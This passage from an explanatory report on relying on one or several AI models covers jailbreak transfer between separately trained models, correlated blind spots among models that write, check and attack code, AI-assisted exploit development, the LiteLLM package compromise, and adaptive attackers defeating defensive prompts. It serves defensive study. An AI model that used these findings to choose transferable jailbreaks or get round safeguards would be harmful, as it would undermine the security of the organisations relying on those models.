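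*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) applies a similar idea to successive versions of a model. The owner replaces a leaked model with a version designed to resist attacks made for the old one, which helps only if the owner notices the leak.

For language models, the best evidence comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 base models, three trained separately on each of 25 datasets, and made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 safety-trained models. The table shows how similarly pairs of models failed. For the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, the last column compares their success on the other.

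| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Same best attack template | Success of the best prompts, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 67% of pairs | 99% |
| Training data only | 0.811 | 27% of pairs | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 92% |

Repeating the safety training added almost no diversity, while training a new base model on the same data added nearly as much as changing the data did. An attacker who knows only the best template for one base model will often have to find a different one for another base model. But the best prompts for one model worked 93 percent as well on a model trained separately, so an attacker with a varied collection would lose little effectiveness.

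The models had at most 1 billion parameters. The prompts were fixed, so nobody tried to adapt an attack to several models at once. Training many models is also expensive. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each training run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time. No company could afford a training run for every customer, although it might afford one for each of a few large groups of customers.

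### Models that write, defend and test the same software

One model may write a program, another may check it for flaws and a third may try to break into it. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the three may share blind spots if they come from the same source. A model tends to overlook the kinds of flaws that similar models tend to write.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure this for any two roles. Suppose one model introduces a flaw in 10 percent of its programs, and a second model, the checker, misses 20 percent of flaws that other people planted. If the two models failed independently, flaws would escape in 2 percent of programs. If the checker instead misses half of the first model's flaws, they escape in 5 percent. The second rate is 2.5 times the first, and this ratio measures how far the pair falls short of independence.

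A difference in vendor is weak evidence of a low ratio, so Ghanem recommends testing each pair of models and retesting whenever either one changes. Tools such as static analyzers, which check code against fixed rules, don't share a language model's blind spots, but they detect only certain kinds of flaw. A human reviewer can also provide an independent check, though Ghanem expects it to be less independent if the reviewer sees the model's verdict first.

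Ghanem reports no new experiment, and nobody has yet tested whether models fail together across all three roles. The case for separate testing is still strong, because the experiments on AI-written programs found that models from different companies had correlated failures.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organizations to treat unanimous agreement between AI agents as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or unfamiliar cases. That advice is hard to follow on its own because agents also agree when they are right. Ghanem's method gives a clearer answer by planting known flaws and counting how many the checkers miss.

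### Whether AI makes variety cheaper to attack

Variety slows attackers because they have to adapt an exploit to each system. Suppose a newly disclosed flaw affects four products, defenders take ten days to patch them, and an attacker needs four days to write an exploit for each. The attacker has exploits for two of the products before the patches arrive. If AI cuts the work to four hours per product, all four exploits are ready on the first day, and variety has protected none of the products. Faster patching would restore some of the advantage.

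There are signs that adapting an exploit is getting cheaper. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also repaired flaws, so this figure is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. In an earlier experiment that Ghanem cites, an AI agent exploited most of a set of known flaws when given a written description of each, but only a small fraction without one. Adapting an exploit is closer to the case with descriptions, because the attacker already knows the flaw.

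The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's tests do not measure how much less effort a second exploit takes once the first one works, and no published study appears to have measured the effort needed to adapt exploits across different systems. It is therefore plausible but unproven that AI is weakening the protection that comes from using different systems.

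Defenders can also use AI to produce many versions of a program quickly, as *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes, but they still have to test and maintain every version.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On March 24, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public site from which most Python developers install packages. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to many model providers.

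According to the LiteLLM maintainers' security notice, the malicious code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent what it found to the attackers. Programs often keep their keys for model providers in environment variables, so the attackers could steal a company's keys to every provider at once. Version 1.82.8 ran the code whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. The maintainers believed the attackers got in through Trivy, a previously attacked security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process.

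PyPI blocked the package the same day. According to the maintainers, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it pinned its components to specific versions.

Having several models didn't help the victims, and each additional provider gave the attackers another key to steal. Organizations avoided the malicious code through ordinary precautions, either pinning their package versions or waiting a day before installing a new release. Keeping each provider's key in a separate service would have limited the loss, and a direct connection to one provider would have let a company keep working while it replaced the gateway.

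### What several models cost to run

A prompt that protects one model may not protect another. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found prompts that nearly eliminated unwanted actions in several models, but concluded that developers have to test the defense on each one. An adaptive attacker got past the strongest such prompt on GPT-4.1-mini within 50 queries. Another version of the attacker failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries, though it used a different helper model, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a company that used Claude Sonnet 5 and added GPT-4.1-mini as an alternative could have given the attacker a way in.

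The results also went out of date, because the attack on GPT-4.1-mini later stopped working for reasons the researchers could not identify. An organization with three models that each change four times a year has 12 updates to test. If it relies on the models to check one another, it also has to retest two pairs of models after each update, or 24 pair tests a year. With five models, it would have 20 updates and 80 pair tests a year.

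Requiring models to agree means paying for at least two answers to every request and deciding what to do when they differ. If each of two models wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless requests, requiring both to accept a request will block between 5 and 10 percent of harmless ones. Using more providers also gives more companies access to confidential data.

An organization that concentrates on one or two models can test them more thoroughly and respond faster to problems. Schneier made a similar argument for operating systems, and the argument is stronger for hosted models because the provider can block a new attack for every customer at once. A small organization with few security staff will usually do better with one well-defended model and strict limits on what it can do.

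A second model is easiest to justify for actions that are rare, expensive and hard to reverse, such as large payments, because a second check costs little compared with the possible loss. For services that mainly need to stay available, a tested standby is often better than using two models all the time, because the standby gives attackers another way in only while it is running.

### Limits on reliance on one model

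A government could cap any AI model's share of a critical industry, as the 2003 report on Microsoft proposed for operating systems. The best argument for a cap is again that each buyer considers only its own losses. A large public buyer could also help keep competing suppliers in business.

A cap on each model's market share would not stop models from sharing weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Two models with half the market each might come from the same base model or teacher model, or run through the same gateway. A cap could also push buyers toward a model that is easier to break. Regulators would have to decide whether to count users, requests or critical tasks, and the shares could change with every new release. No study has tested whether a cap on AI models would reduce the damage from attacks.

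Procurement rules can deal with some of these problems more directly. A public buyer could require suppliers to disclose their product's base model, gateway and any known teacher models. It could also require each critical service to show, perhaps once a year, that it can keep running with its main model switched off. If many services name the same standby model, the buyer can see that a second attack or a surge in demand could stop them all.

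Requiring disclosure and tested fallbacks would also cost money, and suppliers may not know or want to reveal everything about how they trained a model. But these rules would help even if the models turn out to share most of their weaknesses, because a hospital that has practiced working without its main model can also practice working without any. A fixed limit on any model's share would give much less protection in that case. The evidence therefore supports disclosure and tested fallbacks for critical services more strongly than it supports a limit.
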